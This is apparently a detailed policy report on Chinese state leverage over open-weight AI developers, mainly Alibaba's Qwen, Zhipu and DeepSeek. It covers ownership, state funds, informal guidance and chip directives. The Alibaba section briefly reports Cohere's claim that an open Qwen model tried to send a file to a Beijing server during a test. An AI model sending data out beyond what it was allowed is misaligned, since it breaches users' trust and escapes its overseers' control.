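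Zhou stayed at Alibaba. He temporarily took over Lin's duties in March and became the company's chief scientist in June. When rumours spread that he had resigned, Alibaba denied them, and on 10 September he spoke at a Shanghai conference under his new title, according to 正见TrueView. The same column argues that he had lost operational power with each promotion, which may be why his change of job was mistaken for a resignation.

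The disagreement over revenue is better supported. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese outlet LatePost reported in March that people inside Alibaba were questioning whether open models hurt its API sales. They had reason to, because ByteDance, which was competing hard with Alibaba in cloud services, kept its models closed, and Alibaba's consumer app had gained little ground on ByteDance's during a costly New Year promotion. But Cheng explains that open models bring in quick feedback from developers, and that some organisations that adopt them later buy services from Alibaba Cloud.

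Three senior people left Qwen in early 2026. The head of its coding models joined Meta in January. Lin resigned on 3 March and announced it in an X post that gave no reason: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen". Yu Bowen, who led post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, left at about the same time. LatePost linked Lin's exit to a plan to split his team by function, which would have reduced his role and separated stages of training he believed belonged together. *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026) cites a source who blamed a contest between Lin and another Alibaba scientist, Steven Hoi. Neither explanation involves an official or a disagreement over open weights.

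Wu responded in a memo on 5 March, accepting Lin's resignation and saying Alibaba would keep to its open-source strategy, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026). The memo is the best first-hand evidence of the company's policy, but it committed Alibaba to very little. Alibaba released the three closed models within about a month and had opened a flagship model by August. Both moves are compatible with a strategy of opening some models and selling others.

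In late November Alibaba denied a rumour that Zhou Hao, the former Google DeepMind researcher who replaced Yu, had left, and said it would sue the publisher, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief's departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026).

### Telling a commercial decision from an official order

The timing of Alibaba's releases is the best evidence that it closed its flagships for commercial reasons. It chose to keep Qwen3-Max closed thirteen months before the export registration rule took effect. It then opened Qwen3.8-Max only weeks after news that the Ministry of Commerce had called the company in to discuss limits on advanced models. If officials had asked at that meeting for a halt to open releases, Alibaba would have publicly defied them with its strongest model, which would be very unlike its behaviour since 2020.

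The choice of models also fits a commercial motive. An official worried about cyberattacks or weapons would have little reason to begin with an image generator, which Alibaba can sell by charging for each image. Twelve days before Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, Moonshot published a model that beat Qwen4-Max on one of the main coding tests, by Alibaba's own figures. A general ban on open flagship models would have covered Moonshot too.

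Alibaba may also have been concerned about safety or its reputation. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max the next month, it said it had removed training data that would improve the model's attack skills and added safety training on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, Stan reports. A company worried about such incidents might prefer to keep a powerful model on its own servers.

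None of this rules out a private instruction from officials about Qwen4-Max alone. A company's strongest model is usually the most profitable to sell and the most sensitive to release openly, so a manager and a security official would often choose to keep the same model closed. Alibaba's executives already doubted the value of releasing flagship models openly, and a hint from an official might have been enough to persuade them. In that case, even the people involved might disagree about whether the state caused the decision.

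A commercial explanation would be harder to find if Alibaba let a promised release date pass without giving a reason, or stopped publishing small models that earn it little through the API. The same would be true if several developers with different businesses closed their models in the same week. So far Alibaba has done the opposite, promising smaller Qwen4 models in November and publishing one within three weeks.

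An order from Beijing would probably not appear in Alibaba's filings with American regulators. The company has to tell investors about events that matter to its finances, but cancelling a free download might not qualify, and Chinese secrecy law could prevent it from describing an official instruction. Staff would be more likely to reveal an order. Reporters had details of the emergency staff meeting about Lin's resignation on the day it took place, so an order that Alibaba explained to its engineers would probably reach the press. But Wu could instead tell them that the company needed the API revenue, and many of them would believe him.

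## Public money in Zhipu and the other startups

Zhipu relied on public money far more than DeepSeek or Alibaba did. State-linked funds, most of them set up by cities and districts, supplied nearly half of the 8.4 billion yuan it raised before it listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. They invested late and paid high prices, so at the listing they together owned only about 16.5% of the company. That is too little to block even the most serious shareholder decisions, and Zhipu's managers can publish a model's weights without asking shareholders. Officials could hurt Zhipu more by interfering with its computing power, bank credit or plan to sell shares in Shanghai.

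### How a guidance fund works

A finance ministry, a city finance bureau or a state-owned company acting for one of them commits the first part of a guidance fund's capital and tries to raise the rest from private investors. The public body is normally a limited partner, like the outside investors in DeepSeek's partnerships, and lets a general partner choose the investments. The general partner, which can be another state-owned company or a private venture capital firm, earns a yearly fee and a share of the profits.

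Many guidance funds are funds of funds, meaning they invest in smaller funds instead of buying shares in companies. Each smaller fund must also find other investors, so a city can claim to have mobilised several times what it spent. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) counted 1,741 guidance funds in early 2020, which had raised less than half of their combined target of 11 trillion yuan.

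A local government's money can pass through several intermediaries before it reaches a company. When Zhipu listed, the Nantong government (2026) celebrated because a fund of funds in Chongchuan, one of the city's districts, had invested in it. That fund works through several professional managers and is not among the larger shareholders in Zhipu's prospectus, so its money presumably reached the company through someone else's fund. Chongchuan therefore probably has no vote at Zhipu's shareholder meetings.

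City governments usually want local business in return for their money, so they often set a reinvestment ratio. If a city puts 200 million yuan into a fund with a ratio of 1.5, the fund must invest at least 300 million yuan in companies the city counts as local. A startup from elsewhere can often qualify by opening a subsidiary in the city and moving staff or contracts to it.

Zhipu seems to have made such a bargain in Tianjin. On 25 October 2024 it set up a subsidiary there with a registered capital of 950 million yuan, the amount the parent commits to put in. In December a fund backed mainly by Wuqing, a district of Tianjin, completed an investment of exactly 950 million yuan in Zhipu. The matching sums are unlikely to be a coincidence. Zhipu also has subsidiaries in Hangzhou, Shanghai, Zhuhai and Chengdu, and public investors from all four cities own shares in it, but it might have opened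 some of these offices anyway, since it has others in Nanjing and Shenzhen.

Investors also commonly demand a buy-back clause. If the company has not listed by an agreed date, it or its founders must repurchase the investor's shares, usually at the original price plus interest. Private investors in China use these clauses too, but the clauses particularly suit officials, who may have to answer for losing public money.

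In January 2025 the State Council told local governments not to set up investment funds to lure companies from other places, and encouraged them to lower or drop their reinvestment ratios. Existing funds did not lose their holdings.

National funds have different aims from city funds. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, DeepSeek's only direct state shareholder, was created to strengthen the whole industry and has no home city that needs jobs or tax revenue. Its managers are also closer to the central ministries that would be involved in a halt, whereas Beijing would have to go through a mayor to direct a city fund's managers.

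### Who owns Zhipu

Zhipu's prospectus names the people and governments behind its larger investors. Public bodies supplied most of the money in ten funds that hold Zhipu shares.

| State-linked investor | Main source of its money | Date | Paid for new shares (million yuan) | Stake at listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haihe Fuxin Youda Fund | Wuqing district, Tianjin | December 2024 | 950 | 3.57% |
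| Zhongguancun Science City | Haidian district, Beijing | December 2024 | 500 | 1.88% |
| Zhuhai Huafa | Zhuhai city | May 2025 | 500 | 1.88% |
| Zhihui Linghang | Pudong district, Shanghai | May 2025 | 500 | 1.88% |
| Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund | Beijing city | November 2024, May 2025 | 400 | 1.81% |
| Social Security Zhongguancun Fund | National pension reserve | August 2024 to May 2025 | 229 | 1.52% |
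| Hangzhou Chengtou Industrial Fund | Hangzhou city | May 2025 | 350 | 1.31% |
| Daxing Industrial Fund | Daxing district, Beijing | December 2024 | 300 | 1.13% |
| High-tech Orinno | Chengdu's high-tech zone | May 2025 | 300 | 1.13% |
| Junlian Jinfan | Xiamen city | November 2024 | 50 | 0.40% |
| All ten | | | about 4,080 | 16.5% |

The founders and the partnerships that hold staff shares together own almost twice as much. The main technology companies among the shareholders each own less than 4%.

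| Other investor | Date | Paid for new shares (million yuan) | Stake at listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and staff partnerships | From 2019 | | 30.2% |
| Meituan | July 2023 | 300 | 3.91% |
| Ant Group | November 2023 to November 2024 | 600 | 3.65% |
| Tencent | August 2024 | 200 | 1.58% |
| Duoxiang Network, linked to Alibaba | August 2024 | 50 | 1.54% |
| Prosperity7, owned by Saudi Aramco | November 2024 | 213 | 1.13% |

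Some of these investors also bought existing shares. Duoxiang, for instance, bought most of its stake from Ant. Four long-serving Alibaba managers nominally own Duoxiang through partnerships, much as Alibaba managers hold the group's Chinese licences.

The public investors got a small stake for their money because they invested late. Meituan paid the equivalent of 17.42 yuan a share in 2023. In the last round before the listing, from December 2024 to May 2025, the price was 60.52 yuan. State-linked funds provided 3.65 billion of the 4.38 billion yuan raised in that round, or 83%. Without local governments' money, Zhipu might have had to accept a much lower price or slow its research.

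Announcements are a poor guide to state investments. Two Shanghai state investors announced a 1 billion yuan investment in Zhipu in July 2025, according to DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO*. Zhipu's prospectus, published five months later, shows 500 million yuan from the fund they jointly own.

The 16.5% is a minimum. It leaves out small funds whose backers the prospectus does not describe in detail, and public money that came through more intermediaries, as in Nantong. It also excludes Dachen Chuanghong's 1.87% because dozens of other investors supplied most of that fund's money, although a company controlled by a Hunan provincial committee manages it. Adding that stake and three smaller ones that appear to be state-linked would bring the total to about 19%.

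But public bodies do not cast all the votes their money bought. Private general partners run the Tianjin and Shanghai funds, and Legend Capital, a venture capital firm, manages the funds of the pension reserve and Xiamen. These four funds hold 7.4% of Zhipu. State-controlled managers vote the other publicly funded shares, which make up 9.1% of the company, or about 11% if Dachen Chuanghong is included. Wuqing could put pressure on the manager that votes its fund's shares, but its only leverage would be the manager's wish to keep it as an investor.

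### Whether a release would reach a shareholder vote

The most serious decisions at Zhipu, such as a merger, need a special resolution. This takes a two-thirds majority, as at DeepSeek, but only the votes present at the meeting count. Shareholders with more than a third of those votes can therefore block a resolution. If every shareholder attended, the ten state-linked funds would have 16.5% of the votes and would need about 17% more from others to block one.

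Low attendance would help the ten funds, whose 16.5% would amount to a third of the votes if holders of just 49.5% of the shares took part. But the founders' group would surely come to a disputed meeting, and it and the funds together own 46.7%. The funds could therefore block a special resolution alone only if the other shareholders, who own 53%, brought less than 3% of the company's shares to the vote. The founders' group could block one alone at any meeting where less than about 90% of the shares were represented.

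In any case, a blocking vote would do little to stop Zhipu from publishing model weights, because it only blocks actions that need shareholders' approval, and publishing weights does not. Company law leaves business plans to the board, which can delegate product decisions to managers. Releasing a model under an open licence is not a sale either, since Zhipu keeps the copyright.

To stop releases through a vote, the state-linked funds would have to pass their own resolution. They could force a meeting, because shareholders who together hold 10% can demand one, and any shareholder with 1% can propose an agenda item. But the board may refuse an item that lies outside the shareholders' powers. The funds could avoid this by amending the articles of association to require shareholders' consent for releases, but that takes two-thirds of the votes, and the founders could almost certainly block it.

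The state-linked funds could also try to replace the directors, which takes only a simple majority. Zhipu, formally Knowledge Atlas Technology, listed nine directors in December 2025: three executives, three non-executives and three independents. Legend Capital had nominated one of the non-executives, Li Jiaqing. At a fully attended meeting, the funds would need support from holders of another third of the company to win. Private investors would be unlikely to back them without a commercial reason, and the dispute would be public by then.

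### The rights that ended with the listing

Before the listing, Zhipu's investors had much stronger rights than the size of their shareholdings alone would indicate. They could nominate directors, see internal information and, in certain circumstances, make the company buy back their shares. They also approved its annual budget. A state investor that opposed open model releases could have objected to funding them, although the prospectus does not show how much support it would have needed to reject a budget.

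The buy-back rights were a serious threat because Knowledge Atlas Technology could not have repaid everyone who held them. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* valued the shares and other instruments carrying such rights at 10.1 billion yuan at the end of the year, while the company had 2.3 billion in cash. It needed either a successful listing or investors who were willing to wait.

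Zhipu and its investors agreed in June 2025 to suspend the buy-back rights when it applied to list. The rights would return if Zhipu withdrew the application, if a regulator rejected it or if the listing did not take place within twelve months. As a Chinese company, Zhipu had to complete a filing with the national securities regulator before listing abroad. Officials could therefore have revived the buy-back rights by holding up the filing, without any of the public investors acting first.

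As far as outsiders can tell, they did not use this opportunity to oppose open weights. Zhipu openly released GLM-4.5, its flagship at the time, in July 2025, weeks after applying to list, and released GLM-4.6 before the listing. A startup can therefore depend heavily on public money and still release its models openly. But there is no sign that Beijing objected, so we can't tell from this case what would have happened if it had.

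The listing converted the redeemable instruments into ordinary shares and ended the investors' other special rights. It also raised about 4.5 billion yuan for Zhipu, more than all the state-linked funds had invested. Those funds had the most leverage over Zhipu in 2025 and have had less since.

### Control by Beijing or competition between cities

Zhipu's public shareholders arguably give Beijing a form of control over the company, because local governments rescued its last private funding round and the Communist Party appoints the leaders of all those governments. The central leadership could tell the funds to act together.

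But this makes the shares an indirect way for Beijing to influence Zhipu. Beijing would have to instruct nine local governments in seven cities, which would instruct their investment companies, which would press fund managers, some of them private, to call a shareholder meeting where they would probably lose the vote. An official could instead telephone Zhipu's chairman the same afternoon, and the call would have about as much influence even if the funds had never invested.

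The cities are better understood as rivals for a growing company than as investors seeking control. The Beijing government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) presents Zhipu's listing as proof that the city leads the world in large models. It also lists a growing open-source presence among the strengths that attract foreign investors to Chinese developers. A district that has paid for a subsidiary wants the engineers, taxes and publicity it was promised. Three separate Beijing funds bought shares, one for the city and two for districts, which would be an odd arrangement if the purpose were control.

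The cities' stakes have also risen sharply in value. Zhipu sold its shares in Hong Kong at HK$116.20 each, which valued the company at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion), according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). By late June 2026 it was worth $119 billion, according to Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026). At that price, each fund that had paid 500 million yuan (about $70 million) held shares worth about $2.2 billion. Chinese law bars all the earlier shareholders from selling until a year after the listing, so the cities could not sell before January 2027.

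It is less clear whether such gains would lead a city to resist a halt. A halt would leave Zhipu's offices open, its staff employed and its paid services running. Knowledge Atlas Technology reports that 74% of Zhipu's revenue in 2025 came from customers who install models on their own machines. Without a halt, some of them might download an open model instead of signing a contract. A halt could therefore raise Zhipu's sales in the short run, even if the company lost the foreign developers who discover its paid services through free models. A mayor would have little reason to quarrel with the central leadership over a halt with those effects. Because the cities compete with each other, they are unlikely to ask for a halt, but they might well go along with one.

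### The other startups

Public money seems to matter less at MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong a day after Zhipu. MiniMax is a Cayman Islands company whose founder holds shares with extra votes. Alibaba was its largest outside shareholder, with about 14% before the listing. The Chinese press reported in 2025 that a Shanghai state-owned investor had joined one of MiniMax's last private funding rounds. A small stake would give that investor even less influence than Zhipu's city funds have, because ordinary shares carry fewer votes than the founder's.

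Moonshot does not publish a list of its shareholders. The best figure comes from Alibaba, which disclosed in its annual report for the year to March 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of the company. Moonshot has since raised much more money from others, so Alibaba's share has probably fallen substantially. No filing gives the percentage held by any state investor.

StepFun, based in Shanghai, is more like Zhipu. When it announced a round of more than 5 billion yuan in January 2026, the investors included funds linked to Shanghai and two of its districts, funds linked to the cities of Wuxi and Xiamen, and the private equity arm of the state insurer China Life. Tencent also invested. The announcement gave no percentages, so it is impossible to tell whether the public investors together hold enough to block a special resolution.

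Baichuan raised about 5 billion yuan in 2024 from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and public funds from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. It also did not publish the percentage each investor held. The Beijing fund, the AI Industry Investment Fund, bought shares in Zhipu a few months later. It was spreading its money across competitors, as a venture investor would. Baichuan's later retreat from general-purpose models towards medicine shows why spreading the money was sensible.

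### Contracts, credit and computing power

Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million, so it will need outside money for some time. It plans to raise much of that in Shanghai. Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) put the target at 15 billion yuan, almost twice what Zhipu raised from all its investors before its Hong Kong listing. The new shares would make up between 2% and 8% of the company, according to RTHK (2026). At 8%, they would dilute the ten state-linked funds' combined stake to about 15%. But the state's leverage would grow while the application was pending, because Zhipu would be awaiting approval from the same exchange and securities regulator that DeepSeek needs for its own listing.

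Bank credit gives officials a quieter way to apply pressure. At the end of 2025 Zhipu had borrowed 690 million yuan and could draw another 5.2 billion from banks, more than twice the cash it held. Its directors cited the unused credit lines as one reason they expected the company to survive the next twelve months. Zhipu did not name the lenders in its results, but state-owned banks dominate Chinese lending. A bank can often justify not extending a credit line to a company that loses billions, so an outsider would have trouble proving that politics was involved.

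Government contracts are harder to assess because Zhipu's results do not separate public customers from private ones. The company sells to both, and many government offices prefer software that runs on their own machines. One customer accounted for 19% of revenue in 2024, but none reached 10% in 2025, so no single ministry or city could do the company great harm by cancelling an order. A general instruction to public bodies to stop buying from Zhipu could do much more damage, and would probably frighten private customers too.

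Direct subsidies to Zhipu look small. Its "other income", where companies usually record government grants, came to 14.8 million yuan in 2025, about 2% of revenue and less than half a percent of research spending. Some grants may be recorded elsewhere in the accounts. Deferred income, which often includes grants received but not yet earned, rose from 35 million to 180 million yuan, but even 180 million would pay for only about three weeks of research at Zhipu's 2025 rate of spending.

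Much of the state's support for computing goes to other companies first. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes offers by Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half. This lowers a model developer's computing costs by much less than half, because chips cost far more than electricity. If power makes up 15% of the cost of running a cluster, halving the power bill lowers the total by 7.5%, and the provider may keep some of that. Luong notes that the state also helps customers pay for API access and model licences.

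Cities also offer computing vouchers, which repay part of what a company spends on rented chips. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of them in July 2025, along with 300 million for customers who buy model services. Local officials decide who qualifies and could drop a developer from the next list without explanation, but a company with Zhipu's access to investors could replace the lost subsidy.

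Access to the chips themselves would be much harder to replace. Zhipu rents most of its computing power from other companies and says demand has exceeded supply since February 2026. The United States put it on its Entity List in January 2025, which largely cut it off from buying American chips legally. It has since adapted its models to Chinese processors, so it depends more on domestic chipmakers and cloud companies, which also need the government's goodwill. If officials persuaded a large supplier to give other customers priority, Zhipu would have to choose between serving its paying users and training its next model, and its shareholders, public or private, could do little about it.

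## Meetings with leaders and unwritten instructions

The Chinese state gives companies many of its instructions in private, so officials could squeeze Zhipu's supply of chips without publishing an order. Since January 2025 China's leaders have met the founders of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, but the official accounts of those meetings mention no request about model releases. Two episodes involving chips are more informative. In September 2025 large companies dropped their orders for an Nvidia processor within days of a regulator telling them to. After officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, it tried to train a model on them and failed. A halt order would be much more like the instruction to drop the Nvidia orders than the encouragement to use Huawei's chips.

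### Liang Wenfeng and the premier

On 20 January 2025, Premier Li Qiang held a symposium in Beijing to hear opinions on the draft government work report, the annual policy statement he presents to the national legislature in March. Liang was one of nine speakers. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* lists the others: an economics dean, the Party secretary of Zhejiang University (where Liang had studied), a manager from the state bank ICBC, two robotics experts, a specialist in ancient books, a hospital administrator and an Olympic gymnast.

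Liang's remarks have not been made public. The state television report, which Geopolitechs translated, summarises all nine speakers together as praising the previous year's growth and offering ideas on current problems. Li's published reply dealt with fiscal and monetary policy, reform and innovation in general, and did not mention AI.

DeepSeek released R1 the same day, around noon according to Geopolitechs. The invitation probably reflected the attention DeepSeek's V3 model had received in December. It was not a response to R1's success, because officials must have chosen the speakers earlier and Nvidia's record loss came a week later. The accounts of the day do not show that Liang timed the release to suit the meeting. If he did, he presumably expected the premier to approve of an open model.

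### Xi's symposium with entrepreneurs

Four weeks later, on 17 February, Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs in Beijing to encourage them to invest after several years of tighter regulation. RIETI, a Japanese government research institute, counts 31 invited entrepreneurs. Six spoke, including the heads of Huawei, BYD and Xiaomi, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025). Liang did not speak, and Xinhua did not name him. The Standard's *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi* reported that a social media account of the state broadcaster had confirmed his attendance. Jack Ma also attended, four years after the authorities stopped Ant's listing.

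Xi promised private companies equal treatment, easier financing and fewer arbitrary fines and inspections. He also said the Party leadership's decisions must be carried out without compromise, which companies and officials could take as a threat. He was talking about measures to help private business, so the line was probably aimed at local officials who ignored them. He warned companies that all illegal activity would be punished, whoever owned the business, and told entrepreneurs to love their country and contribute to innovation. The published account does not mention AI models or how companies should release them.

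### Later invitations and what they are worth

Li has since invited two more founders of AI startups. Yan Junjie of MiniMax spoke at the symposium on the next work report on 19 January 2026, ten days after his company listed in Hong Kong. Zhang writes in *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan* that Yan was the second representative of an AI company to attend, after Liang. That count omits Robin Li, founder of the search company Baidu, who attended a similar meeting in January 2024, according to ChinaTalk.

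Yang Zhilin of Moonshot attended a meeting on the economy held by Premier Li Qiang in April 2026. By then senior leaders had met almost every major model developer, according to Trivium China's *Li Qiang invites Moonshot AI to econ symposium* (2026). Li held another such meeting on 13 July, where he called for the large-scale commercial use of AI. Xinhua's report on that meeting, *China's premier chairs symposium on economic situation involving experts, entrepreneurs* (2026), doesn't name the entrepreneurs who attended.

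A seat in a legislature or political advisory body would be a more lasting tie than an invitation to a meeting. Lei Jun of Xiaomi, for example, is a deputy to the National People's Congress. But the current deputies began five-year terms in March 2023, before DeepSeek existed, so the list of national deputies is a poor guide to which AI founders the Party now values.

The invitations show that the leadership recognises these companies, and they give each founder a line of contact with senior officials. They also give him something to lose, since investors may react if he is not invited. Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by about 7% on the day of Xi's symposium, when Robin Li did not appear among the guests. Liang is preparing a stock-market listing and would not want investors asking why he had been left out.

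ChinaTalk predicted in January 2025 that official recognition could bring DeepSeek state investment, but also closer scrutiny and perhaps a golden share. DeepSeek received state investment in 2026, but no golden share has been reported.

None of this amounts to an order or to control over releases. DeepSeek published the weights of V3.1 in August 2025 and of V4 in 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 three months after Yang met the premier, and promoted it as the world's largest open model. If Li or Xi had privately asked for a halt at these meetings, the founders would have been openly defying him with these releases. Fortune (2026) reported that the K3 launch coincided with the Shanghai AI conference that Xi addressed in July. A founder who thought the leadership wanted such models withheld would not have launched one then.

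### Window guidance

Window guidance means unpublished instructions that officials give companies in meetings or by phone. The term comes from Japan, whose central bank used to tell commercial banks privately how much to lend. Chinese financial regulators adopted the practice, and the term now also covers informal instructions in other industries. The Ministry of Commerce's meetings with AI developers in July 2026 and the reported advice to DeepSeek staff about foreign travel were informal approaches of this kind.

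A company that receives window guidance usually has no document to show a court, and it may have to guess how serious the official is. Officials can start with a question and turn it into a ban if the company doesn't understand what they want. They can also withdraw an instruction without admitting they gave it. Outsiders learn of window guidance mainly when somebody talks to a reporter, so the known cases are probably those that involved many people or caused visible trouble.

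### The order not to buy Nvidia chips

In August 2025 the United States began to license sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to meet American export limits. Chinese officials were already unhappy. In July the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said on television that the United States did not even sell China its third-best chips, and Beijing moved to restrict purchases afterwards, according to Fortune (2025).

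As a first step, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and several smaller companies in mid-August and asked them to justify buying the H20, according to a Reuters report cited in TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles* (2025). In theory, a company could still have given its reasons and placed its order.

A month later the same regulator went further and told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) cites people who asked not to be named because the decision was not public. The Financial Times, which had three sources of its own, first reported that the order covered all of Nvidia's AI chips. It later dropped the word "all", according to a correction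 in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips and had begun testing them with Nvidia's server suppliers. They told the suppliers to stop work after hearing from the regulator, according to Engadget's *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips*. The instruction, the response and the first press reports came in the same week. No company published its cancelled orders, so the reports don't prove that every buyer fully complied.

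The reports do not give the Cyberspace Administration's legal basis for cancelling hardware orders, and it may not have needed one. Alibaba and ByteDance both run chatbots that it can suspend, so they had reason to obey it even on a matter outside its usual work. Obeying was also fairly easy, because Nvidia had kept the chip's performance below American export limits and the companies could use Chinese chips or the Nvidia hardware they already owned.

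The pressure continued in 2026, though less consistently. In January, Reuters reported that officials had told companies to buy Nvidia's much stronger H200 chips only when necessary. About two weeks later, it reported that Beijing had approved imports of several hundred thousand of them.

### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips

Officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's after R1 came out in January 2025. The Financial Times reported this in August 2025, citing three people, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). Many other outlets repeated the Financial Times report, but none identified the officials or described a penalty for refusing.

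DeepSeek tried to train its next reasoning model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Training is much harder on hardware than inference (running a finished model), because thousands of chips must exchange results constantly for weeks and a fault in a few can interrupt the whole job. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but the team never completed a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Huawei chips for inference. Industry sources blamed problems with the Chinese chips' stability, interconnections and software, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*.

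R2 missed its planned launch in May 2025. The failed training was probably not the only reason. TrendForce cites a Reuters report from June that Liang was dissatisfied with the model's performance, and a Chinese report that attributed the delay to poor training data and a shortage of advanced chips. DeepSeek did not release its next generation, V4, until 24 April 2026, and then only as a preview.

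By that time Huawei's role had grown, though it is unclear by how much. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to V4 while withholding it from American chipmakers. Baptista reported for Reuters that Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. DeepSeek did not say which chips it used for the rest. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* states that the model was still trained on Nvidia hardware. According to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Ditches Nvidia, AMD for V4 Launch*, an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek might have used Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, inside China.

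DeepSeek now plans to train V5 on Huawei chips, according to a report in the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily (cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) describes the Ascend 950 as the planned core of the training hardware. If the plan works, DeepSeek will have taken about two years to do what officials encouraged in early 2025. DeepSeek is also helping Huawei design future chips, two people told The Information for *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*.

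The officials' encouragement may only partly explain this. American export controls had made Nvidia an unreliable supplier, so DeepSeek had its own reasons to want a Chinese alternative.

### Which case a halt resembles

Officials can forbid a purchase more easily than they can make a technical project succeed. Huawei's chips were not stable enough for DeepSeek's training run, even with Huawei's engineers in DeepSeek's office. The comparison is imperfect, because the companies buying Nvidia chips were ordered to stop, while DeepSeek was reportedly encouraged to use Huawei's. But DeepSeek did try, and a blunter instruction would probably not have helped.

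Like the Nvidia order and the suspension of Ant's share sale, a halt to open releases would only require a company to refrain from something. Officials would find it easier to check than a ban on chips, because a company can buy chips through a middleman or rent them abroad, but any open release of weights is publicly visible.

A halt on publishing models would be harder to enforce than the Nvidia order. That order went to a few large buyers, and chips have to pass through Chinese customs. More than a dozen Chinese organisations publish strong models, and an employee can send the weights abroad over the internet. Smuggling a few servers would barely weaken a chip ban, but one leaked copy of a model would permanently defeat the halt for that model.

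Some milder instructions would also be technically difficult to carry out, like the Huawei project. For example, officials might allow a company to publish weights only if nobody could later remove the model's safety training. Developers have no reliable way to guarantee that, so the condition would amount to a ban until the company found one. It could work on the problem for years, as DeepSeek has with Ascend.

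The two cases also suggest that an instruction to the whole industry to halt would probably leak almost at once, while a request to Liang about a single model might stay secret for months. The order about the RTX Pro 6000D went to several companies, which had to explain themselves to suppliers, and it reached the press within days. The encouragement to use Huawei chips went only to DeepSeek and stayed out of the news for roughly half a year, until the project had failed.

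## Travel limits and barriers to leaving China

Officials have also given AI companies unpublished instructions about their staff. In early 2025 they advised leading founders and researchers not to visit the United States, and by May 2026 they required some of them to get approval before traveling abroad. They reportedly barred two founders of Manus, a startup that had moved to Singapore, from leaving China while they investigated its sale to Meta. Such limits make it much harder for a founder to escape a halt order by moving abroad. But they don't stop anyone in China from uploading model weights, and both DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of major models since the approval requirement became known.

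### The reports, from 2025 to 2026

The Wall Street Journal first reported on 28 February 2025 that officials were discouraging AI and robotics executives from visiting the United States and its allies unless a trip was absolutely necessary (summarised in Timsina, 2025, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, Reuters). Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards whom they had met. The authorities feared that travellers would reveal secrets or be arrested, as a Huawei executive had been in Canada at Washington's request. The warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, and there was no formal ban, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*.

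The newspaper cited Liang Wenfeng, who had declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris that February, and the founder of another large AI startup, who had cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing, as examples. Only the second involves an official instruction. Liang rarely appears in public, so he may not have wanted to go.

In March 2025 The Information, citing three people familiar with DeepSeek, reported that the company's executives had forbidden some research and development staff to travel abroad freely. According to NDTV's account of the same report, High-Flyer was holding the passports of key employees. The Decoder noted that it was unconfirmed whether DeepSeek's managers or the authorities had set the rule. Either could have wanted it, since managers might fear losing staff and officials might fear leaks. The number of people affected is also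 unknown, though the rule covered only some of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees at the time.

Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that government agencies now required selected people at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. Some engineers previously had to report their trips, but not necessarily ask permission. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), which carries the full article, describes those affected as founders, researchers and executives. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, which did not always match their rank or employer. Bloomberg could not establish how many people were affected. The industry ministry, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to its questions.

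The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* cites Bloomberg as reporting that researchers were handing their passports to their employers, but Bloomberg's article mentions passport-holding only at state-owned enterprises. DeepSeek therefore remains the only private AI developer where the practice has been specifically reported.

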